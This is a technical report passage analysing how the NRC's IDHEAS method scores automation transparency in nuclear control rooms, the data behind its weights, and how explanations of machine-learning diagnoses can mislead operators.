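The factor's full name is "system and I&C transparency to personnel", where I&C stands for instrumentation and control. The NRC defines it as the impact of these systems' design logic on human performance. This is narrower than automation transparency in the human-factors sense, because it concerns whether operators understand how a system works and depends on other systems, not everything a display might show about what the system is doing. However, the factor applies to any plant system, automated or not.

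The table gives the weight of each attribute for each function. A dash means that the attribute doesn't apply to that function. None of the attributes applies to coordination between teams.

| Code | Attribute | Detection | Understanding | Decisionmaking | Action execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC0 | No impact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SIC1 | In unusual conditions, the system acts differently from how its designers intended | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
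| SIC2 | The system does not reset as intended | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| SIC3 | The system is too complex or opaque for personnel to predict its behavior | – | 2 | – | – |
| SIC4 | The system's failure modes are not transparent to personnel | – | 2 | – | – |

A weight is the error rate with the attribute divided by the error rate without it, so a weight of 2 doubles the estimate when no other attribute applies. The weights of 1.1 are placeholders for effects that have only qualitative support.

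The tank's level control could have any of these problems. It might respond differently when the tank is nearly empty (SIC1). After a test it might stay in manual mode while the crew believes it has returned to automatic (SIC2). Operators might be unable to predict how far it will open the make-up valve (SIC3), or might not realize that it can hide a leak (SIC4).

SIC1 and SIC2 describe equipment that does not behave as intended, which a better display would not fix. A screen could show that the controller is still in manual mode, but the controller would still have failed to reset. The largest weight in the factor, the 10 for action execution, therefore has little to do with poor transparency. A designer who makes automation more transparent can expect credit mainly for removing SIC3 and SIC4, which affect only understanding.

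### Why opacity carries no detection penalty

The likely reason is that IDHEAS separates detection from understanding. Analysts estimate the chance of misunderstanding by assuming the crew has already detected what it needed to. If an operator correctly reads a make-up flow of 90 gallons a minute but can't tell what it implies, that is a failure of understanding. Knowing how the level control works would have helped with that step.

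The separation is less clear in practice. The first step of detection in IDHEAS is to form a mental model of the information to look for. In the masked leak, for example, an operator who doesn't know that the level control compensates for leaks has little reason to check the make-up flow. Opacity could therefore make the crew miss the cue as well as misread it.

Analysts can still use other factors to raise the estimated probability of a detection error. If operators have to search for the cue because no alarm or instruction points to it, the starting probability of missing it is 0.05. If they also lack a mental model that would lead them to it, the starting probability is 0.1. An indicator that doesn't stand out from a crowded background has a weight of 3.

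The choice of factor can make a large difference to the error estimate. An operator could trust a stuck level sensor because of inadequate training on information sources, including how they fail, or because the system's failure modes aren't visible. IDHEAS gives the training attribute a detection weight of 14 but gives the other condition no detection weight.

### From attributes to a probability

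The calculation starts with three of the 20 factors: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. Their attributes have probabilities instead of weights, and the analyst combines these into a base probability:

P<sub>base</sub> = 1 − (1 − P<sub>information</sub>)(1 − P<sub>familiarity</sub>)(1 − P<sub>complexity</sub>)

If none of the three presents a problem, the analyst uses a minimum value of 0.0001 for detection and action execution, and 0.001 for understanding, decisionmaking and coordination between teams.

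The other 17 factors, including transparency, then adjust the base:

P = P<sub>base</sub> × [1 + Σ(w − 1)] ÷ R

Here w is the weight of each attribute that applies, Σ is the sum of the terms in the parentheses, and R is a recovery factor for the chance that the crew corrects its own error. R is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value.

Each weight adds only the amount by which it exceeds 1. Two attributes that each have a weight of 2 therefore triple the base (1 + 1 + 1 = 3), whereas multiplying the weights would quadruple it. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA* also includes a multiplier for interactions between factors, which is set to 1 unless data support another value.

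### The masked leak, worked through

Suppose the crew has noticed the unusual make-up flow and now has to work out what it means. The crew knows about coolant leaks, but the level control makes this one unfold unexpectedly. The analyst records "unpredictable dynamics in known scenarios" (SF1), which has an error probability of 0.0066 for understanding. Making sense of the readings also takes a high level of comprehension (C13), which has an error probability of 0.01. The information is complete and reliable, so it adds nothing to the error probability.

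The base probability is

1 − (1 − 0.0066)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0165

If operators can neither predict the level control's behavior nor see how it could mislead them, SIC3 and SIC4 both apply:

0.0165 × [1 + (2 − 1) + (2 − 1)] = 0.0165 × 3 = 0.0496

(The result uses the unrounded base.) A display that removed both attributes would bring the estimate back to 0.0165, a reduction of two thirds.

Suppose the procedure also fails to tell the crew to look for confirming data when a reading may be misleading. This attribute of the procedures factor (PG7) has a weight of 30 for understanding. The multiplier rises to 1 + 1 + 1 + 29 = 32, and the estimate to 0.529. Removing both opacity attributes then lowers the multiplier only to 30 and the estimate to 0.496, a reduction of about 6 percent.

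The estimate falls by 3.3 percentage points in both cases, although the percentage reduction makes the display look almost worthless in the second. The two falls are equal because the weights add, so each attribute contributes the same amount whatever else is wrong. An analyst should report both figures, since the frequency of an accident sequence depends on the percentage-point reduction. The comparison also suggests fixing the procedure first, because adding the missing guidance would lower the estimate by 48 percentage points.

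### The other ways the crew can fail

The analyst estimates a failure probability for understanding and for each of the other functions that the action requires, then combines these into P<sub>c</sub>, the probability that the crew fails even though it has enough time. The NRC advises analysts to start by treating the whole action as one critical task and to divide it only if conditions differ between its parts.

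The next table does this for the leak, without the procedure problem. The control-room crew acts alone, so coordination between teams doesn't apply. The unpredictable dynamics affect the other four functions, and no alarm or instruction directs the crew to the make-up flow.

| Function | Opaque level control | Transparent level control |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.0506 | 0.0506 |
| Understanding | 0.0496 | 0.0165 |
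| Decisionmaking | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| Action execution | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| **P<sub>c</sub>, all four combined** | **0.104** | **0.073** |

Reducing the probability of a failure in understanding by two thirds lowers P<sub>c</sub> by 30 percent, because the crew is still just as likely to miss the cue. An alarm on make-up flow that removed the need to search would lower P<sub>c</sub> more, from 0.104 to 0.057, even if the level control stayed opaque. This estimate ignores false alarms, which could lead operators to disregard the alarm.

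The missing detection penalty also makes the estimated benefit of transparency smaller. If an opaque system also had a weight of 2 for detection, P<sub>c</sub> would start at 0.152, and transparency would cut it by about half instead of 30 percent. An experiment that measured whether operators notice a masked fault sooner with a transparent display would therefore help determine how much credit to give the display.

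### Opacity, a poor interface or missing information

The factors that could describe the hidden leak have very different numbers. The following assignments are one reasonable reading of the attributes.

| Problem | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Operators read the make-up flow but don't know how the level control uses make-up water | Transparency | Weight of 2 for understanding |
| The make-up flow is on the board but hard to pick out | Interface | Weight of 3 for detection |
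| Operators are unsure which tasks the automation handles and which are theirs | Interface | Weight of 9 for action execution |
| The control room has no make-up flow reading | Information | Base of 0.2 for understanding and decisionmaking |
| The level sensor is stuck and shows a normal level | Information | Base of 0.3 for understanding and decisionmaking |

To distinguish a transparency problem from a problem with the interface or the information, it helps to imagine that every relevant reading is correct and easy to see. If the crew would still be confused because it doesn't know how the system works, the problem is transparency.

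By this test, much of what human-factors specialists call automation transparency falls outside IDHEAS's transparency factor. A display that shows who is responsible for each task addresses the interface, and one that adds a missing flow reading addresses the information. Only an explanation of the controller's logic or limits clearly addresses the transparency factor.

The choice can matter more than the transparency weights themselves. "Key information is masked" is one of the examples that the NRC gives for largely incomplete information, with a base probability of 0.2. An analyst could apply it to the leak because the level control masks the falling level. Another analyst might reply that the make-up flow is available, so nothing essential is missing. The three possible estimates for understanding are:

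| How the analyst records the leak | Before the new display | After the new display | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity only | 0.050 | 0.0165 | 3-fold |
| Masked information only | 0.213 | 0.0165 | 13-fold |
| Both | 0.640 | 0.0165 | 39-fold |

All three rows have the same crew, leak and display, and use the earlier values for familiarity and complexity. In each, the display is assumed to remove the recorded problem completely. The last row counts one problem twice, which inflates both the original risk and the apparent benefit of the display.

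To prevent double counting, the NRC tells analysts to assess the three base factors first, then skip any attribute of another factor that repeats a condition they have already recorded. For example, if a procedure requires judgment to choose among several strategies, the analyst should record that choice under task complexity and not add the attribute for procedure wording that requires judgment.

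Analysts could make a similar mistake with controllers that fail to reset. SIC2 has a weight of 10 for action execution. The interface factor has a separate attribute, also weighted 10, for confusion about the state of a control, such as when it resets automatically without clear indication. An analyst who chose both attributes for the same controller would multiply the base error probability by 19. For a long but straightforward procedure, with a base of 0.001, the estimate would be 0.019 instead of 0.01.

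### Credit for a good display

Every attribute in IDHEAS raises the error estimate, and no weight is below 1. At best, a factor is in its "no impact" state and leaves the estimate unchanged. Within the transparency factor, an outstanding display is therefore treated the same as one just good enough to remove SIC3 and SIC4.

A good feature can lower the estimate in three ways. It can remove an attribute of its own factor, remove or ease an attribute of another factor, or help the crew recover from an error. The NRC's example of the second way is training for a particular type of scenario, which can make the scenario familiar. A display that predicts when the make-up supply will fall short might have a similar effect. If it removed both the unpredictable dynamics and the opacity, the estimate for understanding would fall from 0.0165 to 0.01, the value for complexity alone.

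Partial improvements are harder to credit because each transparency attribute has only one value. Some other attributes, such as distraction, can be weak, moderate or high, and the IDHEAS software interpolates between those values. If a display explains the level control's normal behavior but not its limits, an analyst can remove SIC3 and keep SIC4. But if operators can predict the behavior only some of the time, the analyst has no published weight between 1 and 2 to use.

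Operators' preferences don't change the error estimate by themselves either. For example, the NRC treats a hot, humid room as having no impact if people are uncomfortable but make no more errors than usual. By the same reasoning, a crew's enthusiasm for a new display would not justify a lower estimate unless the display reduced errors.

The original estimate may contain no transparency penalty, which is a bigger obstacle to credit. For actions in the main control room, the manual's worksheet includes a prewritten statement that transparency has no impact, because the systems "should be transparent to the operators due to their training". An analyst who uses this statement for the leak gets 0.0165 both before and after the new display. To claim the threefold reduction, the analyst would first have to show that the existing level control is opaque and raise the old estimate to 0.0496.

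The ready-made statement suits a simple controller that crews have used for years better than it suits new software. Xing and Chang warn in *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* that the behavior of digital systems may be less transparent to personnel. They applied IDHEAS to two simple actions that involved operating or maintaining digital equipment. On-screen controls remove the feedback people would get from seeing and touching a physical switch, and make it harder for colleagues to check their work.

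Xing and Chang also point out that digital systems can reduce workload and simplify actions, which may offset some of these problems. In one of their cases, designers had removed indicator lights to give operators less to monitor. A design that reveals less can therefore help with one factor while hurting another, so an analyst should assess both effects instead of assuming that more disclosure is better.

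When it is unclear whether the transparency factor applies, the analyst can calculate the estimate with and without it. The NRC recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for uncertain attributes that could affect important results. The analysis should cover every affected human action in the risk model, because an opaque controller may complicate more than one. For the leak, adding SIC3 and SIC4 triples the estimated error probability for understanding, so an analyst shouldn't dismiss them merely because the action takes place in the control room.

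### Recovery from a first mistake

A crew that misreads the leak may still correct its mistake. In the earlier example, the low-level alarm sounds 19 minutes before the pumps are in danger. If the crew first blames a faulty sensor, the alarm could prompt it to reconsider and trip the reactor.

The NRC allows credit for recovery only if four conditions hold:

- The crew can still go back and perform the failed task correctly.
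- A cue reveals the mistake.
- Someone is responsible for watching for that cue.
- Enough time remains after the cue to correct the mistake.

The alarm could meet all four in this case, if 19 minutes is long enough. With a recovery factor of 2, the estimate for understanding would fall from 0.0496 to 0.0248. But the 2 is a judgment, because IDHEAS-ECA gives no reference values. Experts' estimates for an earlier version of IDHEAS ranged from 2 to 20, but those estimates were for licensed crews following well-practiced procedures in the control room.

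The base probabilities and weights come from tasks in which people check their own work or a colleague checks it. Dividing by a recovery factor for ordinary checking would therefore count that checking twice. To justify the factor, the analyst needs a specific additional opportunity to catch the error, such as a later alarm or a procedure step that verifies an earlier one.

The opportunity should also be reasonably independent of the first mistake. If the low-level alarm uses the same stuck sensor that misled the crew, it won't sound. Even with working sensors, a crew that misunderstood the make-up flow once may misunderstand it again.

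An analyst could easily count the benefit of a transparent display twice. If the display shows the make-up flow and explains what it means, the analyst can remove SIC3 and SIC4, which divides the estimate by 3. If the analyst also used a recovery factor of 3 because the same display might help the crew notice its mistake, the estimate would fall to 0.0055, a ninth of its original value. Separate recovery credit would be more defensible if the display gave a new warning later, for example when the predicted and measured levels started to diverge.

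Automation can also reduce opportunities for recovery. Xing and Chang note that faster digital systems leave people fewer chances to catch an error before it has consequences. If the Idaho prototype moved both valves within seconds, a crew that had accepted a wrong diagnosis might have no time to press the stop button. Moving the valves by hand would be slower but would give a second operator a chance to object.

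### Running out of time

IDHEAS accounts for crews that would have made the right response but were too slow separately from the formula with weights. It uses P<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. The time required includes detecting the cue, understanding it, deciding, acting, and waiting for the plant to reach the condition that counts as success. If a valve takes two minutes to close, for example, those two minutes are included.

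Most crews take a similar time, but a few take much longer. The NRC therefore recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, which has a long tail of slow crews. If the time available is a single fixed value, the calculation is

P<sub>t</sub> = 1 − Φ[ln(time available ÷ median time required) ÷ σ]

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, ln is the natural logarithm and σ (sigma) measures how much crews' times vary.

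Suppose 20 minutes are available, the median crew takes 10, and σ is 0.5, which means the slowest 5 percent of crews take more than 2.3 times as long as the median. The expression in brackets is ln(20 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.5 = 1.39, which gives P<sub>t</sub> = 8.3 percent. If a better display lowers the median to 8 minutes, the expression becomes 1.83 and P<sub>t</sub> falls to 3.3 percent, which removes about 60 percent of the failures caused by running out of time.

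The result depends heavily on σ. For control room actions, the NRC suggests 0.28, based on an analysis of operators' completion times. With that value, the same improvement lowers P<sub>t</sub> from about 0.7 percent to 0.05 percent. The proportional reduction is larger, but few crews would have run out of time even without the improvement.

Using a single value for the time available also makes P<sub>t</sub> too low, because operators may have less time than expected. In an example from the NRC's manual, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. If the time available is fixed at 30 minutes, P<sub>t</sub> is 0.00013. If it also varies, following a lognormal distribution with a 95th percentile of 35 minutes, P<sub>t</sub> is 0.0029, about 22 times higher. A Weibull distribution with the same median and 95th percentile gives 0.025. Analysts should therefore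 test more than one distribution when the margin is narrow.

Suppose the time available in the leak calculation has a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 minutes and a σ of 0.3. The improvement from 10 to 8 minutes would then lower P<sub>t</sub> from 11.7 to 5.8 percent, instead of from 8.3 to 3.3 percent. The display helps in both cases, but the remaining risk is considerably higher when the available time is uncertain.

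Transparency can also increase the time available. IDHEAS measures this time from when the crew acknowledges the cue until it is too late to act. In the earlier illustration, the crew has 19 minutes if it reacts to the low-level alarm but 135 if it reacts when the make-up flow first becomes unusual. With a median response of 10 minutes and a σ of 0.5, P<sub>t</sub> is 10 percent in the first case and practically zero in the second. This could help far more than a faster response, but only if someone notices the make-up flow.

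### When clearer but slower is worse

The analyst finally combines P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>t</sub> into the overall human error probability. The table uses the earlier values of P<sub>c</sub> for the leak, a fixed available time of 20 minutes and a σ of 0.5.

| Level control | Median response | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>t</sub> | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 10 minutes | 10.4% | 8.3% | 17.8% |
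| Transparent, faster response | 8 minutes | 7.3% | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Transparent, same response time | 10 minutes | 7.3% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Transparent, slower response | 12 minutes | 7.3% | 15.3% | 21.5% |

In the last row, the crew understands the leak better but is more likely to fail because it spends two extra minutes on the display. Such a delay is plausible, since participants in one of the base-defense experiments made better decisions with more disclosure but took longer to respond. In this example, once the display adds about a minute to the median response, the delay cancels the benefit of better understanding. A longer time window would give the crew more time to read, so the same display could lower the error estimate for a slow leak and raise it for a fast one.

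## The data behind the transparency weights

The leak estimates use weights of 2 for opacity. The largest weight in the transparency factor is 10, for a system that fails to reset. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compiles the studies behind such numbers. The draft the NRC released in 2020 has about 20 entries for transparency, but only one experiment among them compares error rates with and without a more transparent display.

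### What the studies compared

To calculate a weight, the NRC's staff need error rates for the same task with and without a particular problem. For transparency, Xing and colleagues found no such rates from working nuclear plants or other industries, and no expert estimates. They had only laboratory and simulator experiments and tallies of the causes of past accidents. The table shows the main experiments.

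| People and task | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers using software that advises on conflicts between aircraft | With or without a display meant to make the advice transparent | 6% errors with it, 11% without |
| People monitoring a system while doing two other tasks | A monitoring aid that was 91% reliable, or no aid | 41% of targets missed with the aid, 3% without |
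| 20 pilots in a simulated flight with automation failures | No comparison | 70% made errors about what the automation was doing |
| 25 pilots in four simulated flight events | No comparison | 55% failed to detect an automation failure |
| Six pilots doing a flight-tracking task | How long the automation stayed in control | Tracking error 25% larger with 60-second periods than with 15-second ones |
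| People identifying threatening targets | With or without a display of uncertainty | 87% accuracy with it, 83% without |
| Nuclear crews following normal procedures | Transparent or traditional automation displays | Scores of 67.5 and 75.9 out of 100; no difference in a second comparison |

Most of these experiments are about how people work with automation in general. No entry describes a system that learned its behavior from data, so an analyst who applied the weights to a neural network would be extrapolating from older kinds of automation.

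The nuclear results are performance scores from Halden experiments. Xing and colleagues note that these experiments changed several conditions at once. On their own, the scores would be no reason to set a weight above 1.

### Where the weights of 2 come from

The air traffic experiment is the most likely source. The software's advice was right 80 percent of the time. When the advice was right, controllers made errors in 5 percent of cases without the extra display and 2.5 percent with it. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 30 and 10 percent. These ratios of 2 and 3 match Xing and colleagues' conclusion that poor transparency makes errors of understanding two to three times as common. The NRC's weight is at the bottom of that range.

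However, the display was a "vertical situation display", which showed controllers the aircraft's altitudes, so some of the improvement may have come from better information about the traffic rather than from insight into the software. IDHEAS would treat that as an information problem.

One of the two weights of 2 also has better support than the other. It applies to systems that are too complex or opaque to predict, and it fits the air traffic experiment reasonably well. The other applies to failure modes that personnel can't see, for which the draft has only tallies, such as 5 of 34 aircraft accidents in which people did not understand the automation. A tally can't yield a weight because it doesn't show how often people who did understand the automation made errors.

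Together, the two weights triple the leak estimate for understanding. Across all advice, right and wrong, the air traffic controllers' error rate was only 1.8 times as high without the display as with it. If that is the whole effect of opacity, the leak estimate should rise only from 0.0165 to 0.030. Tripling is easier to defend when the automation misleads the crew, as the level control in effect does.

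The draft also helps explain why poor transparency has no detection weight. Xing and colleagues report that detection errors were 1.25 to 3 times as common with poor transparency. But they listed every entry that concerns detection alone under a poor division of work between people and automation, an attribute that the NRC later dropped from the factor. The 1.25 also matches the figure for the six pilots' tracking errors, which measure tracking accuracy rather than missed signals.

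### The weight of 10 and the placeholders

The draft contains no source for the weight of 10. Xing and colleagues found no data on how the transparency factor affects action execution. A similar attribute of the interface factor, also weighted 10, has no entry in the draft either.

The NRC's staff may have found data for the number before the agency published its manual in 2022, or they may have chosen it by judgment. The risk consultant Stetkar (2020) quotes their acknowledgment that they filled gaps with "interpolation, judgment, and benchmarking" in *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*, his review of the general IDHEAS method.

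A weight of 1.1 is a placeholder for a condition with only qualitative evidence. A weight of 1.2 means that studies measured performance in a way that staff can't convert into error rates, for example by timing a task. Neither weight represents a measured increase of 10 or 20 percent in errors. If a new display removed an attribute weighted 1.1, the error estimate would fall by up to 9 percent, but that reduction would come from the placeholder rather than a measured effect.

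### Judgment in turning data into numbers

Few studies isolate a single condition, so staff adjust the raw error rates. Xing and colleagues give the example of the minimum probability of a detection failure, for which they had 12 data points. In one, operators in simulator training missed alarms at a rate of 0.0021. Other conditions might have contributed to the misses, so staff divided the rate by 5 to 10. After similar adjustments to the other data, they settled on a minimum of 0.0001, about a twentieth of the simulator rate. The adjustment may be reasonable, but it depends on judgment about conditions not identified in the data.

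The draft also contains mistakes. One row gives 0.005 divided by 10 as 0.0002 instead of 0.0005. Xing and colleagues warn that nobody had independently verified the entries and advise analysts to check them before use.

The NRC released a final version of the database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) that July. Both came out after the 2022 manual, so an analyst who needs to defend a transparency weight should look it up in these reports rather than in the draft.

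### Errors with automatic rod control

The NRC also asked Idaho National Laboratory for data on digital control rooms, including the effect of automation. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, reanalyzed an experiment on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator. Twenty professional operators and 20 students started up the simulated reactor in up to three ways: with automatic functions throughout, with manual control of the control rods, or with manual control of the feedwater.

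In automatic mode, participants set a reactivity target with a slider and pressed "Go". In manual mode, they chose one of four control rods and moved it with arrow buttons while watching its position. Park and colleagues coded each task as 1 if it used the automatic function and 0 if manual. They coded each participant's attempt as 1 for an error and 0 for no error, then tested whether the two codes were related.

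| Group | Spearman correlation | Logistic regression result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.066* | 2.651* |
| Students | 0.094* | 4.119* |
| Operators | 0.035 | 1.683 |

An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

Park and colleagues interpret the regression results as ratios, with errors 2.65 times as likely on automated tasks as on manual ones. They call these figures regression coefficients, but a true logistic coefficient of 2.65 would multiply the odds of an error by about 14. The figures are probably odds ratios, which are close to ratios of probabilities when errors are rare. The correlation of 0.066 is very weak, since automation accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in errors.

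The likely cause was that many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic rod control was running. During the start-up, participants had to use bypass valves to keep that temperature below 399°C, or the reactor would trip. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may prevent this lapse, since the operators showed no significant effect. But the operators' estimate was also above 1, and the analysis did not compare the two groups directly. The results may also be less certain than they appear, because each participant contributed several tasks.

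Counting errors per task also makes automation look worse, because automatic rod control involved fewer tasks. Suppose a start-up takes 4 automated tasks with an error rate of 2.65 percent, or 12 manual tasks with a rate of 1 percent. A participant would then make slightly fewer errors per start-up with automation (0.106 on average) than without it (0.12), even though each automated task has a higher error rate.

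The experiment changed who moved the control rods, not how much participants could see of the automation, so it did not measure the effect of transparency. A fully automatic controller can show its target, limits and next action, or nothing. To measure the effect of transparency, researchers would have to keep the automation the same and change only the display. The result of 2.65 is therefore no evidence for or against the weights of 2, although the numbers are similar.

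### Whether weights should add or multiply

IDHEAS adds its weights, whereas many older methods multiply them. For the two opacity weights alone, the choice makes only a modest difference.

The difference is much larger when the crew also lacks procedure guidance, which has a weight of 30. If the analyst adds the weights, removing the opacity lowers the leak estimate by only 6 percent. If the analyst multiplies them, the result is 2 × 2 × 30 = 120, which would make the probability an impossible 1.98. Even if the analyst capped it at 1, removing the opacity would halve it. The estimated benefit of a transparent display therefore depends heavily on whether the weights are added or multiplied, which has little to do with transparency.

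Stetkar objected that the NRC had not justified adding the weights together. In an example in the draft method, lack of experience had a weight of 1.75 and task complexity a weight of 2.08, but together they had a weight of 2.67. The NRC's staff called the simple sum, 3.83, "slightly higher". Stetkar pointed out that using the sum would make the error estimate more than 40 percent too high.

The published formula is more accurate than that comparison suggests. It adds only each value's excess over 1, giving 1 + 0.75 + 1.08 = 2.83, which is 6 percent too high. Multiplying would give 3.65. The example supports the formula, but Stetkar is right that one example proves little, especially since the NRC offered that chapter's numbers only as demonstrations.

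He also asked whether experts outside the NRC had reviewed the formula or tested it in practice. The NRC later commissioned a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) compares existing methods and draws on interviews with eight developers and researchers. Most of the methods multiply the factors' effects, but the developers generally attributed this to convention. The few papers that had examined the question favored addition.

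That partly supports the NRC, but almost all the interviewees believed that the factors affect one another, which Baweja and colleagues say might justify multiplying the weights. For instance, an opaque controller probably causes more trouble for a poorly trained crew than for a well-trained one. IDHEAS can't represent this because it adds the weights for training and transparency. It is also the only one of the methods that separates base factors from modifying ones. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors together.

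Stetkar also wanted a scale for every factor, perhaps from 0 to 10, with examples of what the values mean. The NRC's staff agreed that a scale would be good practice but did not supply one. Two analysts applying the transparency factor can therefore disagree about whether a level control is "too complex or opaque" and have no reference case to settle it.

Xing and colleagues found that studies define transparency inconsistently. Many count a system as transparent if it presents information, even though people may not use that information.

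### How many trials a weight needs

More simulator runs would seem the obvious remedy, but the number required is very large when errors are rare. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, at the 5 percent significance level. The approximate number of independent trials per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

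The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

| Error rates compared | Trials needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.002 | About 23,500 |
| 0.0165 and 0.0496 (misunderstanding the leak) | About 455 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | About 430 |
| 0.10 and 0.30 (air traffic controllers given wrong advice) | About 60 |

The first and third rows are both for a weight of 2, but the first requires more than 50 times as many trials because it has so few errors to count.

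Testing the threefold penalty for the leak would take about 910 runs in total. According to Park and colleagues, a Korean program collected 165 training records from digital control rooms in three years. At that rate, collecting 910 records would take more than 16 years, even if every crew faced the same leak. The Korean crews ran each of 20 scenarios only 5 to 12 times.

Several runs by one crew provide less information than the same number of runs by different crews. If each crew did eight runs, and the correlation between runs by the same crew was 0.1, researchers would need 1.7 times as many runs as they would with a different crew for each run.

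### What simulators can measure instead

Measuring response times takes far fewer crews than measuring error rates, because every run provides a time whether or not the crew fails. Analysts need these times to estimate the probability that a crew runs out of time. If a display cut the median response from 10 minutes to 8, and crews' times varied as much as the NRC suggests for control room actions (a σ of 0.28), about 25 crews with each display would be enough to detect the improvement.

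Simulators can also reveal large effects. In training data compiled by Xing and colleagues, operators made 13 diagnosis errors in 1,718 attempts in standard scenarios and 8 in 69 attempts in anomalous ones. The error rate was about 15 times as high in the anomalous scenarios, a difference large enough to be clear even from 69 attempts, but a doubling could easily go undetected in the same data.

To detect smaller effects, researchers can give operators many short tasks instead of a few long scenarios. In one Halden study of this kind, operators misidentified trends 33 percent of the time with conventional numerical displays and 13 percent with graphical ones. In a similar test of transparency, researchers could freeze the simulator and ask operators why the make-up valve is open or what the level control will do next. The resulting ratio of error rates would be more relevant to nuclear operators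 than the air traffic result. But the Halden tasks had a time limit, no wider scenario and no colleague to check the answer, so an analyst would have to assume that the ratio also holds in a real control room.

Xing and colleagues think researchers could work out how performance scores from earlier experiments relate to error rates. That would let the NRC use decades of Halden results that it has mostly had to leave out.

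Simulators can also show how often crews correct their mistakes. In another Halden study, five US crews faced three difficult emergencies and recovered from only 1 of 17 errors of understanding. That is a recovery factor of about 1.06, far below the illustrative factor of 2 that halved the leak estimate. In the Korean digital control rooms, crews corrected 10 of 77 execution errors, a factor of 1.15. Both samples are small, but they suggest that an analyst needs strong evidence to assume a crew will catch its own misunderstanding of a leak.

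## What explanations of machine-learning advice do to operators' judgment

Crews seldom catch their own misunderstandings in difficult scenarios, so a machine-learning model that diagnoses a leak could help a great deal. But the model will sometimes be wrong, and developers add explanations partly so that crews can recognize its mistakes.

### Four explanations of one diagnosis

Suppose a neural network trained on simulated faults reports a leak in the demineralizer loop. Nobody can follow the network's whole calculation, so explanations of its output are post hoc. The table shows four common kinds.

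| Explanation | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Feature-importance chart | Two equal bars, one for the make-up flow and one for the difference between the flows into and out of the demineralizers |
| Similar past case | Readings from an earlier confirmed leak beside the present ones |
| Confidence figure | 99.9 percent |
| Written rationale | "Make-up flow is 90 gallons a minute, compared with a usual 3, and the tank level is steady, so coolant is probably escaping." |

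To make the chart, software changes the model's inputs and records how the output responds. Suppose the model reports a leak whenever the make-up flow is high or more coolant enters the demineralizers than leaves them. During a real leak, both conditions hold. If the software resets one input at a time to its normal value, the other still triggers the diagnosis, so both score zero. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, instead introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Whichever input comes first produces the diagnosis, so each gets 50 percent. Both charts are correct for the same model, but the first would suggest that neither reading mattered.

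An importance chart also shows which readings influenced the model, and those readings may not come from the system at fault. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display that colors plant systems red, orange or yellow according to their contribution to the diagnosis, so that operators can decide which causes to investigate first. During the masked leak, this display might show the make-up system in red even though it is working properly.

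Software finds a similar case by calculating the distance between the present readings and stored ones, and which case is closest can depend on how it scales the readings. Suppose the level is now 49 percent and the make-up flow is 90 gallons a minute. One stored case is a leak with readings of 47 and 95, and another is a deliberate addition of water with readings of 50 and 60. With the raw numbers, the leak is much closer (a distance of 5.4, compared with 30). If the software first divides each reading by its typical variation, say 0.5 points of level and 40 gallons a minute, the deliberate addition is closer (2.1, compared with 4.0). Some designs search only among cases with the same diagnosis as the model's, so the case they find will always appear to confirm it.

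The confidence figure usually comes from a formula that turns the network's scores for the possible faults into shares of 100 percent. The formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If a demineralizer leak scores 9, a stuck make-up valve 2 and a leak elsewhere 1, the demineralizer leak gets 99.9 percent. The shares must add up to 100 percent even when the real fault is not on the list.

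The training data can also distort the figure. Suppose the simulated faults included as many demineralizer leaks as stuck valves, but in the real plant stuck valves are 100 times as common as either of the other two faults. Even if 99.9 percent was right for the simulated faults, the correct figure for the plant would be about 92 percent. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data, react to instrument faults and lose accuracy when moved from a simulator to a real plant.

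A language model can write a plausible rationale from the network's diagnosis and the readings, but that rationale may have little to do with how the network calculated the diagnosis. Having the language model make the diagnosis itself would not solve this problem. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025), the internal reasoning behind such a model's recommendation is difficult, if not impossible, to verify.

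*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard. A conventional detector first decides whether the process changed, an instrument failed or the data were corrupted, or leaves the cause undetermined. A language model then writes the explanation. Software replaces that explanation with a standard template if it names a different cause, contains a number missing from the evidence or recommends an action that does not fit. These checks keep the explanation consistent with the detector, but if the detector mistakes a stuck sensor for a leak, a fluent account of a leak will pass every check. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have also separated diagnosis from wording, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

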